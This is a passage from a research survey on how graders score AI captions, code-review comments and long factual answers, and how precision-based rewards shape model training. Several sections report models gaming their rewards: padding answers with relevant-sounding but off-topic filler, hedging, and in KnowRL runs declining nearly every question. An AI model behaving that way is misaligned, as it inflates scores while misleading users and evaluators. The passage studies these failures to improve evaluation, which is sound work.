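Many newer graders use a language model to compare a description with a human caption. Lian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Describe Anything*, found limits to this method when testing DAM, their model for describing a chosen region of an image or video. On VideoRefer-Bench, a test of video descriptions, GPT-4o compares each description with a reference caption, without seeing the video, and scores it for several qualities, including freedom from hallucination.

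In one video, a man talks and gestures. The reference caption describes him as having short black hair and a black jacket, "as if reporting news". DAM wrote a paragraph about how he clasped his hands, raised them and changed his expression. GPT-4o gave the description 1 out of 5 for hallucination because the reference did not mention the gestures and expressions. Lian and colleagues call the evaluation invalid because these details were correct, and write that such scoring "discourages the model from generating detailed captions."

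The scores support part of their argument. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Model | Freedom from hallucination | Appearance | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elysium | 3.59 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 2.43 | 3.31 | 3.11 |
| DAM | 2.58 | 3.30 | 3.03 |
| DAM, after training on similar data | 3.09 | 3.61 | 3.34 |

Elysium had the best hallucination score but was the least informative model in the table, describing almost nothing about appearance or movement. A developer who compared only hallucination scores would choose it.

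However, Lian and colleagues were defending their own model's score. They say that DAM often gave correct details that the reference lacked, but they don't say how many of its lost points this explains. Their example is also less clear than they suggest, because DAM's caption had the man in a denim shirt, which conflicts with the black jacket in the reference. GPT-4o's explanation didn't mention this conflict.

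DAM's hallucination score improved from 2.58 to 3.09 after training on captions of videos from the same source as the test videos. The model may have learned which details the reference captions usually include, or it may have become more accurate. Its scores for appearance and movement also improved, so it did not improve by saying less.

### Questions instead of a reference caption

The researchers built their own test, DLC-Bench, which doesn't use reference captions. It has 892 questions about marked regions of photographs. Language models drafted lists of properties, and people corrected the lists and checked every question. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers the questions by reading the description being tested.

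Positive questions cover details that a good description should include, such as the position of a stove's control panel. A correct detail earns one point, a partly correct detail earns half a point, an omission earns nothing, and a wrong detail loses one point. Negative questions cover likely mistakes, such as calling the stove's surface an induction cooktop. A description earns one point for avoiding the mistake and loses one for making it. A description that misidentifies the object can't earn points on either kind of question.

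This removes the penalty for true details the test's makers did not anticipate, and rewards those they anticipated. DAM got 52.3% on the positive questions and 82.2% on the negative ones, averaging 67.3%. The best other model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 62.5%.

The average still rewards descriptions that say little. A description that only named the object correctly would score 0% on the positive questions and 100% on the negative ones, for an average of 50%. Most of the models in the study scored lower than that, so the two results are more informative separately.

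A description can also include false details without losing points if no question covers them. In the researchers' example, the stove has coil burners, but the description says it has "a smooth, flat cooktop". The description still earned the point on the negative question because it did not mention an induction cooktop.

Another option is to use a fuller reference. *PerturboLLaVA* (2025) argues that earlier hallucination measures favour "a short but confident answer", and scores both precision and recall against unusually detailed human captions of 1,000 images. It defines a hallucination as something that contradicts the reference, but its precision formula counts anything in the model's caption that doesn't match the reference as hallucinated. The definition and the formula agree only if the reference confirms or contradicts every claim, which even a very detailed caption can't do.

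### Checking each difference against the image

In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a judge model lists the differences between a reference caption for an image and the caption from the model in training. For each difference, it determines which caption the image supports and records any errors in either. By default, false claims have a weight of 1.6, omissions 1.25 and problems of style 1.

The study tests two rewards. Let *D* be the number of differences, *M* the total weight of the errors in the model's caption and *R* the total weight of those in the reference:

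$$\text{relative reward}=\frac12-\frac{M-R}{2\times1.6\,D},\qquad \text{actor-only reward}=1-\frac{M}{1.6\,D}$$

Suppose the judge finds four differences. The model's caption has one false claim and one omission, the reference has one omission, and both captions are right on the fourth point. The relative reward is 0.38 and the actor-only reward is 0.55. If the model then adds a true detail that the reference omits, the judge should record a fifth difference and another omission by the reference. The rewards rise to 0.48 and 0.64. If the added detail is false, they instead fall to 0.30 and 0.44. Closed-world scoring would have penalized the true detail and the false one equally.

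The study measures the results on a separate test of 160 images with human-written captions. A judge sorts the differences between the model's caption and the human caption into three types: claims that contradict the human caption, claims that add to it, and facts that the model left out. The judge then checks the first two types against the image and counts a claim as a hallucination only if the image shows it to be false. A claim that the image confirms or can't settle is not counted as an error, even if it contradicts the human caption. Facts that the model left out count as omissions, never as hallucinations.

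The researchers started with a version of Qwen3-VL-32B trained on examples by Gemini 3 Pro to write long captions. For comparison, they also trained it with simpler rewards, in which the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, with or without seeing a reference. All versions used GRPO. The table shows F1 scores on a public captioning benchmark.

| Training | Average | Counting objects |
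|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Single score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Single score, without reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 |
| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 |

On the 160 images, both single-score rewards reduced hallucinations but increased omissions. They also made captions much shorter, especially when the judge had no reference. In that case, gaps in a reference can't have caused the shortening. The judge's instructions were to reward coverage, but to penalize hallucination more than omission.

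A judge without a reference may also miss omissions. One judge found 0.80 missing facts per image when it had the human reference, but only 0.44 when it checked the same captions without it. An incomplete reference can therefore encourage detail, provided the grader uses it to find omissions and does not treat claims absent from it as false.

Checking claims against the image did not remove the trade-off between errors and omissions. With equal weights for all errors, the relative reward led to 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts per image. Penalizing serious errors more heavily than the default led to 1.32 and 0.92. The best balance depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people in which some preferred fuller captions and others more accurate ones. Too much reward for detail also harms captions, and *CCCaption* (2026) lists overly long descriptions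 and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning.

### The cost of accepting ambiguous claims

ClaimDiff-RL calls its hallucination count a conservative estimate because its test accepts claims that can't be checked against the image. A caption could describe a man as waiting for his sister, and the claim would pass unless something in the picture contradicted it. Comparisons between models could also be misleading if one model made more of these claims than another.

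In training, the researchers took more care to prevent vague answers. The judge's instructions treat "possibly red" as an error if the image clearly shows red, but allow it if the image is unclear. A further penalty cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedging phrase beyond an allowance of one per 90 words. Training with the relative reward produced 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words without this penalty and 0.89 with it. A model can therefore learn to hedge even when the judge has the image and instructions to penalize hedging.

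Three human experts checked about 300 of the judge's verdicts from the test and found 87% correct. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training references and judged captions in both training and the test, so some of the improvement on the 160 images could come from learning Gemini's preferences. The relative reward also improved results on the public benchmark, which is some evidence against this.

### Text without an equivalent of the image

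Parts of this method would work for text. A grader can use a reference to find points to compare, count omissions separately from false claims, and avoid rejecting a claim just because the reference lacks it. For some tasks, it can also check the thing described, such as the spreadsheet behind a written report. But for a biography, it usually has only other texts, which also have gaps.

The treatment of ambiguous claims therefore matters much more. Song and colleagues had people compare claims with search results. A closed-world grader would accept 55% of those claims, while the rule from the ClaimDiff-RL test would accept 97%, including any invented claims that the search results neither supported nor contradicted.

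The protection against hedging would be weaker too. A judge can object to "possibly red" because the colour is visible in the image. If a biography gives a birth date as "possibly 1874" and no source settles the date, the judge can't tell whether the hedge reflects real uncertainty or is only there to avoid a penalty.

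## Code review comments checked against human reviewers' comments

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a *pull request*, which shows the lines they want to add or remove. Colleagues then comment on any problems before the change goes in. Many teams now also have a model review the change, and researchers often grade the model by how many of its comments match the human reviewers' comments. Closed-world scoring fits this task especially poorly because it counts a comment as a false alarm if no human reviewer made it. A summary should contain only what its source supports, but a code reviewer is most useful when it finds a fault that nobody has listed yet. Under this scoring, a model could get a perfect score by only repeating the human comments, which would add nothing to the review.

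### How many unmatched comments are valid

In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had ChatGPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, review code from 179 open-source pull requests. Human reviewers had made 447 comments asking for improvements. The model fully matched 10% of them, or 23% counting partial matches. Of the model's 1,290 comments, 1,189 did not match any human comment, even partially. If unmatched comments counted as false, the model's precision would be 8%.

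The researchers read 292 of the unmatched comments and felt able to judge 269. They considered 115 (43%) meaningful and 68 (25%) not meaningful. The other 86 (32%) were generic, such as requests to double-check the change. One meaningful comment reported a bug that the human reviewers of Certbot, a tool for managing website certificates, had missed. The new code should have shortened two long lists of domain names, but it saved the shortened second list under the name of the first.

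If the sample is typical and all the matched comments were valid, about 45% of the model's comments were worth making, nearly six times the closed-world figure. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers did not work on these projects and could not always tell what the programmers intended. Accepting every unmatched comment would also be a serious mistake, since more than half of those the researchers judged were generic or wrong.

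Crupi and colleagues found that the model made fewer comments when given more context, but not better ones. With all the changed files in a pull request and as many related files as would fit, it reported no problems in 56% of pull requests, up from 4%. Of the unmatched comments that the researchers could judge, 31% were meaningful, down from 43%.

### Whether programmers act on a comment

In its main test, *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) counts a comment as useful if the programmer went on to fix the problem it described, without using human reviewers' comments. A language model checks this for public pull requests, and a tool's precision is the share of its comments that programmers acted on.

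To check this measure, experts judged 150 comments from 11 tools without seeing how the programmers had responded. They judged that 91 (61%) identified real issues, including 55 they had rated only partly accurate because a later change had already fixed the problem. The tools' automated precision averages about 54%, weighted by each tool's share of the sample. The experts' figure was higher than the automated one for every tool except Qodo, where it was 36% and the automated figure was 49%.

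The two measures ranked the tools similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But some tools had only six or seven comments in the sample, so this is weak evidence about any one of them. Programmers also ignore valid comments, sometimes because a problem is minor or they plan to fix it later. They may act on easy suggestions more often than on important ones, which would favour a tool that mostly proposed quick renamings.

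CodeReviewBench also includes a conventional reference list of 136 issues that experts identified in 50 pull requests. Zhang and colleagues grouped the comments that matched nothing on the list and found 41 concerns that at least three independent families of tools had raised. For example, five tools warned that a page displayed unfiltered HTML, which could let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Some of the other concerns were minor. Agreement between tools also doesn't prove that a concern is valid, because tools with similar training may make the same mistakes.

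The list also contained at least three issues that were wrong or debatable, including an objection to a feature of the Python version the project was written for. Issues missing from the list lower a tool's measured precision and can raise its measured recall, because there are fewer issues to find. Adding to the list doesn't quickly solve this, since each new pass over the same 50 pull requests found real issues that the previous one had missed.

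In a separate comparison from the one with the experts' judgments, the tools' ranking by precision on this list has a correlation of 0.69 with their ranking by programmers' responses. Their ranking by F1 has almost no correlation with the ranking by responses (−0.05). Most of the researchers work for Martian, the company that runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it tests.

### One pull request scored in four ways

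Suppose human reviewers listed four faults in a pull request, and two models then reviewed it. The cautious model made three comments. Two matched the list and one was false. The thorough model made twelve comments. Three matched the list, five described real faults missing from the list, three were true but trivial, and one was false. Two thirds of the cautious model's comments were true, compared with eleven twelfths of the thorough model's.

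The table shows their scores under four ways of treating unmatched comments, with the cautious model first. For the enlarged reference, engineers checked findings from several models and added six faults to the list, including four of the thorough model's five.

| Treatment | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count unmatched comments as false | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.38 |
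| Give true but unlisted comments a third label and ignore them | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Enlarge the reference | 0.67 / 0.58 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.31 / 0.64 |
| Report recall only | – | 0.50 / 0.75 | – |

The cautious model has the higher F1 only under closed-world scoring. It still has the higher precision with the enlarged reference, because the thorough model's trivial comments and its comment on the one real fault still missing from the reference count as false.

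The treatments also differ in how easily a model can exploit them. If the thorough model added eight more trivial comments, its F1 would fall from 0.38 to 0.25 under the closed-world treatment and from 0.64 to 0.47 with the enlarged reference. Its third-label and recall-only scores would not change. Eight invented faults would lower the third-label score but not the recall-only score.

### Counting unmatched comments as false

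Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used closed-world scoring to test whether it helps to have a different model review a model's work. The reference was a set of 150 errors planted in 30 items, of which a third were code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Planting errors ensures that the tester knows what was changed, but the items may have already contained other errors. Song acknowledges that correctly reporting one of those counted as a false positive. Nobody checked the false positives by hand, so it is unknown how many were real errors.

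When the reviewers also saw the original request, GPT-5.4 found 38% of the planted errors with a precision of 29%. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% with a precision of 35%. A developer who looked only at precision would choose Gemini, which found about half as many of the planted errors. Gemini may have made fewer false claims, or it may have reported fewer of the errors that were already in the code.

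### Giving unmatched comments a third label

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses a judge model to sort models' review comments into three groups. A comment is "confirmed" if a human reviewer raised the same issue, "plausible" if it is correct and reasonable but no human raised it, and "fabricated" if it makes a false claim or refers to code that isn't there. The judge therefore checks unmatched comments against the code, much as some caption graders check captions against the image. Among eight models, the average share of fabricated comments ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3 70B.

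The overall score weights recall at 0.40, precision at 0.25 and the confirmed share of all comments at 0.05. It subtracts 0.25 times the fabricated share and applies a further penalty if plausible comments exceed 70% of the review. Smaller terms cover matters such as repetition. Kumar does not specify whether plausible comments lower precision. In the invented example, the thorough model leads by 0.16 on the main terms if plausible comments are left out of precision, but by only 0.04 if they count as wrong. Plausible comments make up 67% of its review, so it narrowly avoids the further penalty.

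The label "plausible" covers both comments that identify a serious fault everyone missed and trivial remarks. If precision ignores plausible comments, the cautious model could halve its fabricated share, and so raise its score, by adding three trivial ones. The method also needs a reliable judge. Kumar applied the written criteria to 30 comments without seeing the judge's verdicts, and 83% of the labels matched. A second judge model agreed with the first on 79% of 127 comments.

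### Enlarging the reference

In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with 391 issues from human reviews of 200 pull requests. They had six models review the same code, and about 80 software engineers checked 2,145 of the models' comments. This added 1,114 issues, for a total of 1,505. The method resembles pooling in search evaluation, except that it also includes the human reviewers' issues. The models found only 31 of the 391 human issues, so people and models mostly noticed different things.

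The larger list is probably still far from complete. Of its issues, 1,027 were found by only one model, and only 11 were found by three. If the models had found nearly everything, their findings would overlap more. The scoring still treats any issue missing from the list as false. Six models supplied findings, including all five that Zhang and colleagues tested, which gives those five an advantage over any model that did not contribute.

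An enlarged list of issues can also reward trivial comments. The engineers checked whether a comment was correct, and 626 of the 1,505 issues concern readability and ease of maintenance. One asks the programmer to remove an empty function or explain its purpose, and finding it earns the same credit as finding a security hole.

In AACR-Bench, whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a cautious or a thorough reviewer depended on how it was used. It made few comments as an agent that could explore the project, and many when it received one piece of the change at a time.

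| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 39.9% | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| One piece at a time, no added code | 8.7% | 42.9% | 14.5% |

The agent has a slightly higher F1 than the thorough version, although it found only about a quarter as many listed issues. By these figures, the thorough version made roughly 7,400 comments, of which about 6,800 matched no listed issue. If 1% of those were real faults that the agent had missed, adding them to the list would give the thorough version the higher F1. The ranking therefore depends on the list being almost complete, which is unlikely given the lack of overlap.

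### Reporting recall only

In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) do not score reviewers on precision. They tested whether a model finds more faults in a coding agent's code when the model can also read a record of how the agent worked. GPT-5.6 Sol did all the reviewing and had also written the 882 reference comments, which were based on comparing the agents' code with known solutions. Average recall rose from 23.0% without the record to 30.4% with the best way of presenting it.

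Luo and colleagues state that their score measures how much of the reference a review covers, not whether every comment is correct. Reporting a real fault outside the reference doesn't lower the score, but neither does inventing one, so a reviewer could raise its score by commenting on everything. Their comment counts suggest this is unlikely to explain the improvement. In one of the six setups, the best method covered 129 reference comments with 394 of its own, while review without the record covered 99 with 376.

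They also separately score the 51 reference comments that explain why the code failed its task's tests, to guard against gains that come only from trivial comments. Recall on these 51 rose from 22.9% to 40.4%, a larger gain than on the rest.

Running the code can show whether some unmatched comments are correct, without a reference list. One example from the same study involves a data-conversion library that lets programmers set custom rules. The reviewer suspected that a new function ignored these rules, so it wrote a rule that always returned 999, ran the function and got 1. The fault is therefore real, whether or not anybody had listed it. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 104 papers for *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* and recommend more tests that run the code, along with scoring against several references. Tests can't determine whether a function's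 name is clear, though, so some comments will still need human judgment.

### Faults found and faults invented

OpenAI's CriticGPT is an early example of the trade-off between finding more faults and inventing more. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues described training this version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into the code and recorded them as a reference. Raters judged separately whether the criticisms contained invented problems or petty complaints, so a criticism did not count as false just because it went beyond the inserted bug.

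CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported more that didn't exist. To control this tradeoff, the researchers generated many possible criticisms and chose among them using a learned quality score plus a bonus for each passage of code criticised. Raising the bonus made reviews fuller but increased the number of nonexistent bugs reported, and the researchers could adjust it without retraining the model. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

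Current tools balance precision and recall differently. In a comparison of 11 tools on CodeReviewBench, CodeRabbit ranks eighth on a version of F1 that favours precision and first on one that favours recall. Greptile falls from second to seventh.

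## Training on the share of supported claims

A misleading precision score can make a developer choose the wrong code review tool, and using that score as a training reward changes the model itself. The reward is the share of an answer's claims that a grader accepts. If the grader is closed-world, like VeriScore, this training discourages true claims missing from the reference as well as false ones.

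In theory, a model trained this way should state only its safest claim. In the most detailed experiment so far, the model instead wrote more supported claims than before, and some of them had little to do with the question.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from their employer, Meta, to reason about the facts before answering. They had a larger model write 7,000 factual questions of the kind people ask chatbots, such as how credit card interest is calculated.

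The researchers first had the model write ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and trained it to imitate the most precise answer to each question. They then used reinforcement learning on the other 4,000 questions, with four answers to each. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so checking these 16,000 answers one after another would have taken about three weeks. The researchers rewrote it to run many steps at once, which cut the time to under five seconds per answer.

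If an answer has *n* claims and the grader accepts *S* of them, the reward is

$$r=\frac{S}{n+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu J$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the number of claims to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has none. The second term rewards detail, with each additional supported claim adding less than the one before. In the third term, *J* is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much the detail and relevance terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

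Suppose the grader accepts 21 of an answer's 30 claims, the judge prefers the answer, *λ* is 0.01 and *μ* is 0.1. The three terms are 0.68, 0.03 and 0.10, for a total of 0.81.

Chen and colleagues added the detail term to discourage the model from raising its score by writing less. But a model rewarded for the number of supported facts can add correct facts that don't answer the question, which the relevance term is meant to discourage. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

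The table shows average results on six sets of questions. In the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Imitation stage only | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
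| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision reward raised precision by almost 25 points, but GPT-4o chose the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term improved precision and detail further, but GPT-4o chose the resulting answers even less often. The researchers found general statements in these answers that were true but less relevant to the question.

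The relevance term largely fixed this and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance terms as their main model, so it had no separate reward for detail. In the last row, a heavier weight on detail brought the problem back.

### Why the answers gained detail

When Chen and colleagues trained with a precision reward, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but only because unsupported claims more than halved. They warn that training on precision leads to much shorter and less detailed answers, but these results don't show that.

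The model lost detail in the imitation stage, which cut supported claims by more than a quarter. The most precise of ten answers often leaves out the doubtful parts, so a model that imitates such answers learns to write less. Reinforcement learning started from this less detailed model, so it added more detail than a comparison with the original model suggests.

The researchers trained another version on pairs of better and worse answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%, because the model would otherwise have learned to be brief. Preventing brevity was not enough to keep the answers useful. This version made 25.7 supported claims per answer, slightly more than the original, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the much less detailed answers from the imitation stage.

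Reinforcement learning did not shorten the answers, partly because of the extra 1 in the first term of the reward. At a precision of 0.7, an answer with 10 claims earns 0.64 and one with 30 claims earns 0.68. An answer whose only claim is accepted earns just 0.50, despite perfect precision.

The extra 1 also makes more claims worth adding. A claim raises the modified term if its chance of passing exceeds the term's current value, which is lower than the answer's precision. Suppose a model could make seven claims, whose chances of passing fall from 95% to 65% in steps of five percentage points. Plain precision is highest if the model states only the first claim, while the modified term is highest, at 0.71, if it states the first five.

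This term keeps answers from shrinking to a sentence, but it probably can't explain why answers grow to 40 claims. Going from 30 to 40 claims at a precision of 0.7 raises the term by less than 0.01. The researchers also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a difference that small isn't scaled up.

Precision itself creates a stronger incentive to add general statements. If the grader accepts 21 of 30 claims, adding ten that are almost certain to pass would raise precision from 0.70 to about 0.78. Deleting the nine rejected claims would raise it to 1, but the model would have to identify them. It can add safe statements about the wider topic without any more information about the subject.

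The model also learns only from answers it writes. An answer with one safe claim may score highest under plain precision, but training has little chance to reinforce it if the model almost never writes one.

The results on Factory-Hard, a set of especially hard questions, are consistent with padding. The main model's supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, although the training questions came with no new facts. GPT-4o preferred the main model's answers only 47.1% of the time, compared with 54.4% across all six sets. The model may have recalled facts that the original model left out, but it may also have added general facts despite the relevance term.

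The smaller differences in the table should be read with caution, because the researchers report only one result for each reward. With *λ* at 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, which seems too small an incentive to explain all of the increase. The researchers also didn't have people check the answers, and they relied on Google results for both training and testing. Some of the gain in precision could therefore come from the model choosing claims that are easier to find online, which would raise coverage without making the model more accurate.

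### Precision rewards in a larger model

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason, using FActScore as the reward. In a second version, they also rewarded the number of claims. In the table, recall is measured against a target of 32 supported claims for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact. GPT-4.1 judged which answers were better.

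| Training | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact answers preferred to the starting model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.40 | – |
| FActScore reward | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 30% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 70% |

The FActScore reward barely changed recall, but GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers only 30% of the time. Rewarding the number of claims improved recall on both sets but lost most of the gain in precision on LongWiki. In this study, extra detail made GPT-4.1 much more likely to prefer an answer, while Chen and colleagues' detail term had the opposite effect with GPT-4o. The judges, models and questions all differed, so we can't tell from these studies when extra detail becomes padding.

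The effect also depended on the starting model. When Li and colleagues used the FActScore reward on a model that had learned only to predict text, recall fell from 0.66 to 0.53 on LongWiki but rose slightly on LongFact, from 0.61 to 0.63.

### Retraining five methods

Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods to test whether they could reproduce the reported gains. They call Chen and colleagues' method FactGRPO.

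| Method | What training mainly favours |
|---|---|
| FLAME | the more precise of two long answers |
| FactAlign | long answers with an above-average F1, plus individual supported sentences |
| KnowRL | correct short answers, then "I don't know", then wrong answers |
| FactGRPO | precision and relevance in long answers |
| FAITH | short answers that match a known answer |

None of the methods improved substantially on the untrained model. On long answers checked against web search, only two gains were statistically significant, both after the researchers had removed irrelevant claims. FactGRPO's F1 on biographies rose by 0.017, and precision rose for FAITH, whose biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims.

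Chen and colleagues reported that their method raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 47.1%, but in Amatya and colleagues' reproduction it rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%. This is weak evidence against the method, because the reproduction ran for only 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.70 to 0.72, so the model had barely begun to learn the rewarded behaviour.

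*Only Say What You Know* had more success with another reproduction, which trained several models with a reward that also combined precision, detail and relevance. Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 on five sets of questions rose from 61.5 to 68.0, and the gain can't come from brevity alone because F1 includes recall. The larger Qwen3-14B gained less than two points, while two smaller Qwen3 models each lost less than one. The method therefore seems able to work on the model Chen and colleagues used, but it may not help others much.

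Amatya and colleagues' other comparisons have similar limits. They trained each method once, with smaller budgets than the original teams, on an 8B model and four sets of English questions. They also had to replace some data and reward models that the original teams had not released.

They separately reproduced FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters. Its biographies scored 2.6 points higher on FActScore than those of a model with ordinary preference training, while the published gain was 5.6 points. On general requests, a judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time, whereas the original team had reported 51.2%. The substitute reward models and a newer judge may explain part of the difference, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that FLAME makes a model more factual without making it less helpful.

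### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues use the term *filler* for claims that are supported but don't address the question. When they asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, FactGRPO's answer began with a disclaimer that the model might have no information about him. It then described what garden designers do and named several famous ones. Another answer gave the origins of a man's first name and surname instead of describing his life.

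The answer about Suarez scored 0.93 on the precision term. "I don't know" contains no claims and would score 0, so padding earns far more reward than an honest refusal. The relevance term was mistakenly missing from the training run that produced this example, but including it would not have changed which answer scored higher, because it can add at most 0.1.

For each version that wrote at length, between 36% and 46% of the biographies contained filler. The table shows the average number of supported claims per answer and how many of them a language model judged irrelevant.

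| Version | Biographies: supported | Biographies: irrelevant | General requests: supported | General requests: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.0 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.9 | 18.2 | 3.7 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 1.3 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 1.3 | 20.8 | 3.9 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 1.1 | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the models exploit their rewards. Their examples show that the FactGRPO reward can favour filler, but the table doesn't show that training caused much of it. The original model wrote more irrelevant claims per biography than any trained version. On general requests, the irrelevant share of supported claims was modestly higher for FactGRPO (25%) than for the original model (20%). The true amounts are probably lower for every version, because the language model that counted irrelevant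 claims tended to overcount them.

Chen and colleagues' longer experiment, in which GPT-4o's preference for the answers fell as precision and detail rose, is therefore the better evidence that training causes filler. It is indirect evidence because they did not count irrelevant claims.

### One-word answers and refusals

FAITH produced the shortest biographies, averaging three words, compared with 274 for the original model. They also had the highest average precision of any version, 37.4%, because a biography with only one claim scores 100% if that claim is accepted.

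The biographies were already down to three words after FAITH's imitation stage, which uses the known answers to short questions, so reinforcement learning did not cause this collapse. A developer could easily mistake it for a model learning to exploit precision, so length is worth measuring after each stage of training.

FactGRPO's training was meant to make long answers more factual, but its imitation stage made the model guess more on short questions. On SimpleQA, the share of questions the model declined fell from 81% to 42%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 18% to 9%. Reinforcement learning then changed these figures very little.

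KnowRL carries the opposite risk. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' five runs of the original method, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of the time. The fifth run combined an initial imitation stage with a lower learning rate, and the model declined only 0.2% of the time.

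The KnowRL team's released model also declines often. It declined 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the measure excludes questions the model declines.

### Vague answers

The imitation stages made answers shorter, while Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning apparently made them less relevant. There is less evidence that training on precision makes individual claims vaguer. The most direct evidence is in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), in which Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward. The share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 62% to 41%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. They report that the model could exploit the reward with irrelevant facts or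 "high-level, trivially true statements". They give examples but don't measure how often this happened.

In the Meta study, the researchers deliberately taught the model to be vague when unsure. They wrote two examples of good reasoning for it to follow. In one, the writer can't remember whether two or six people died at a strike and decides to mention only "multiple casualties". This is sensible if the writer is unsure, but it means that any vagueness in the trained model may come from these examples rather than the reward.

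The original model's description of Bellevue Hospital in New York included an invented founder and an invented number of emergency visits. The trained model left out both and added the hospital's street address, so it had not simply become vaguer. But it also filled space with remarks such as that the hospital had adapted to the city's needs.

None of these studies measured specificity across a whole set of answers. Counting supported claims can't detect a change in specificity, because "multiple casualties" and an exact number of deaths each count as one claim. A measure of information like the one Jiang and colleagues used would be better suited to this.

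### Separating precision from gaps in the reference

Neither Chen, Kulikov and colleagues nor Amatya and colleagues varied how much the reference covered during training. Their results therefore can't show how much of the brevity or filler arose because true claims were missing from the search results.

One of Li and colleagues' experiments comes closer to separating the two causes. They trained a small model to recognise true claims, using only claims that Wikipedia supported or contradicted. They then used this model's average score for an answer's claims as the main reward in reinforcement learning, without consulting a reference. Precision on LongWiki rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but recall fell from 0.66 to 0.37. A precision reward can therefore cut detail sharply even if the grader doesn't count unreferenced claims as false.

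The reward also penalized long answers, but this doesn't explain the drop, because versions with the same penalty and an added reward for covering known facts kept their recall at 0.68 or higher. On LongFact, however, the same precision reward left recall almost unchanged, at 0.63 compared with 0.61 before training.

An experiment in *Only Say What You Know* suggests that gaps in the reference would shorten answers too. The researchers taught a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then base its answer on the reliable steps. The training labels came from VeriScore, so a step could be labelled unreliable only because the search found no support for it. When the researchers randomly changed "reliable" labels to "unreliable" in the finished model, its answers became shorter, and the reverse change made them longer. An incomplete reference could create the same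 kind of wrong label during training. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same reward, but with some of the reference documents removed for one of them.

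## Rewards that require support and rewards that punish only contradiction

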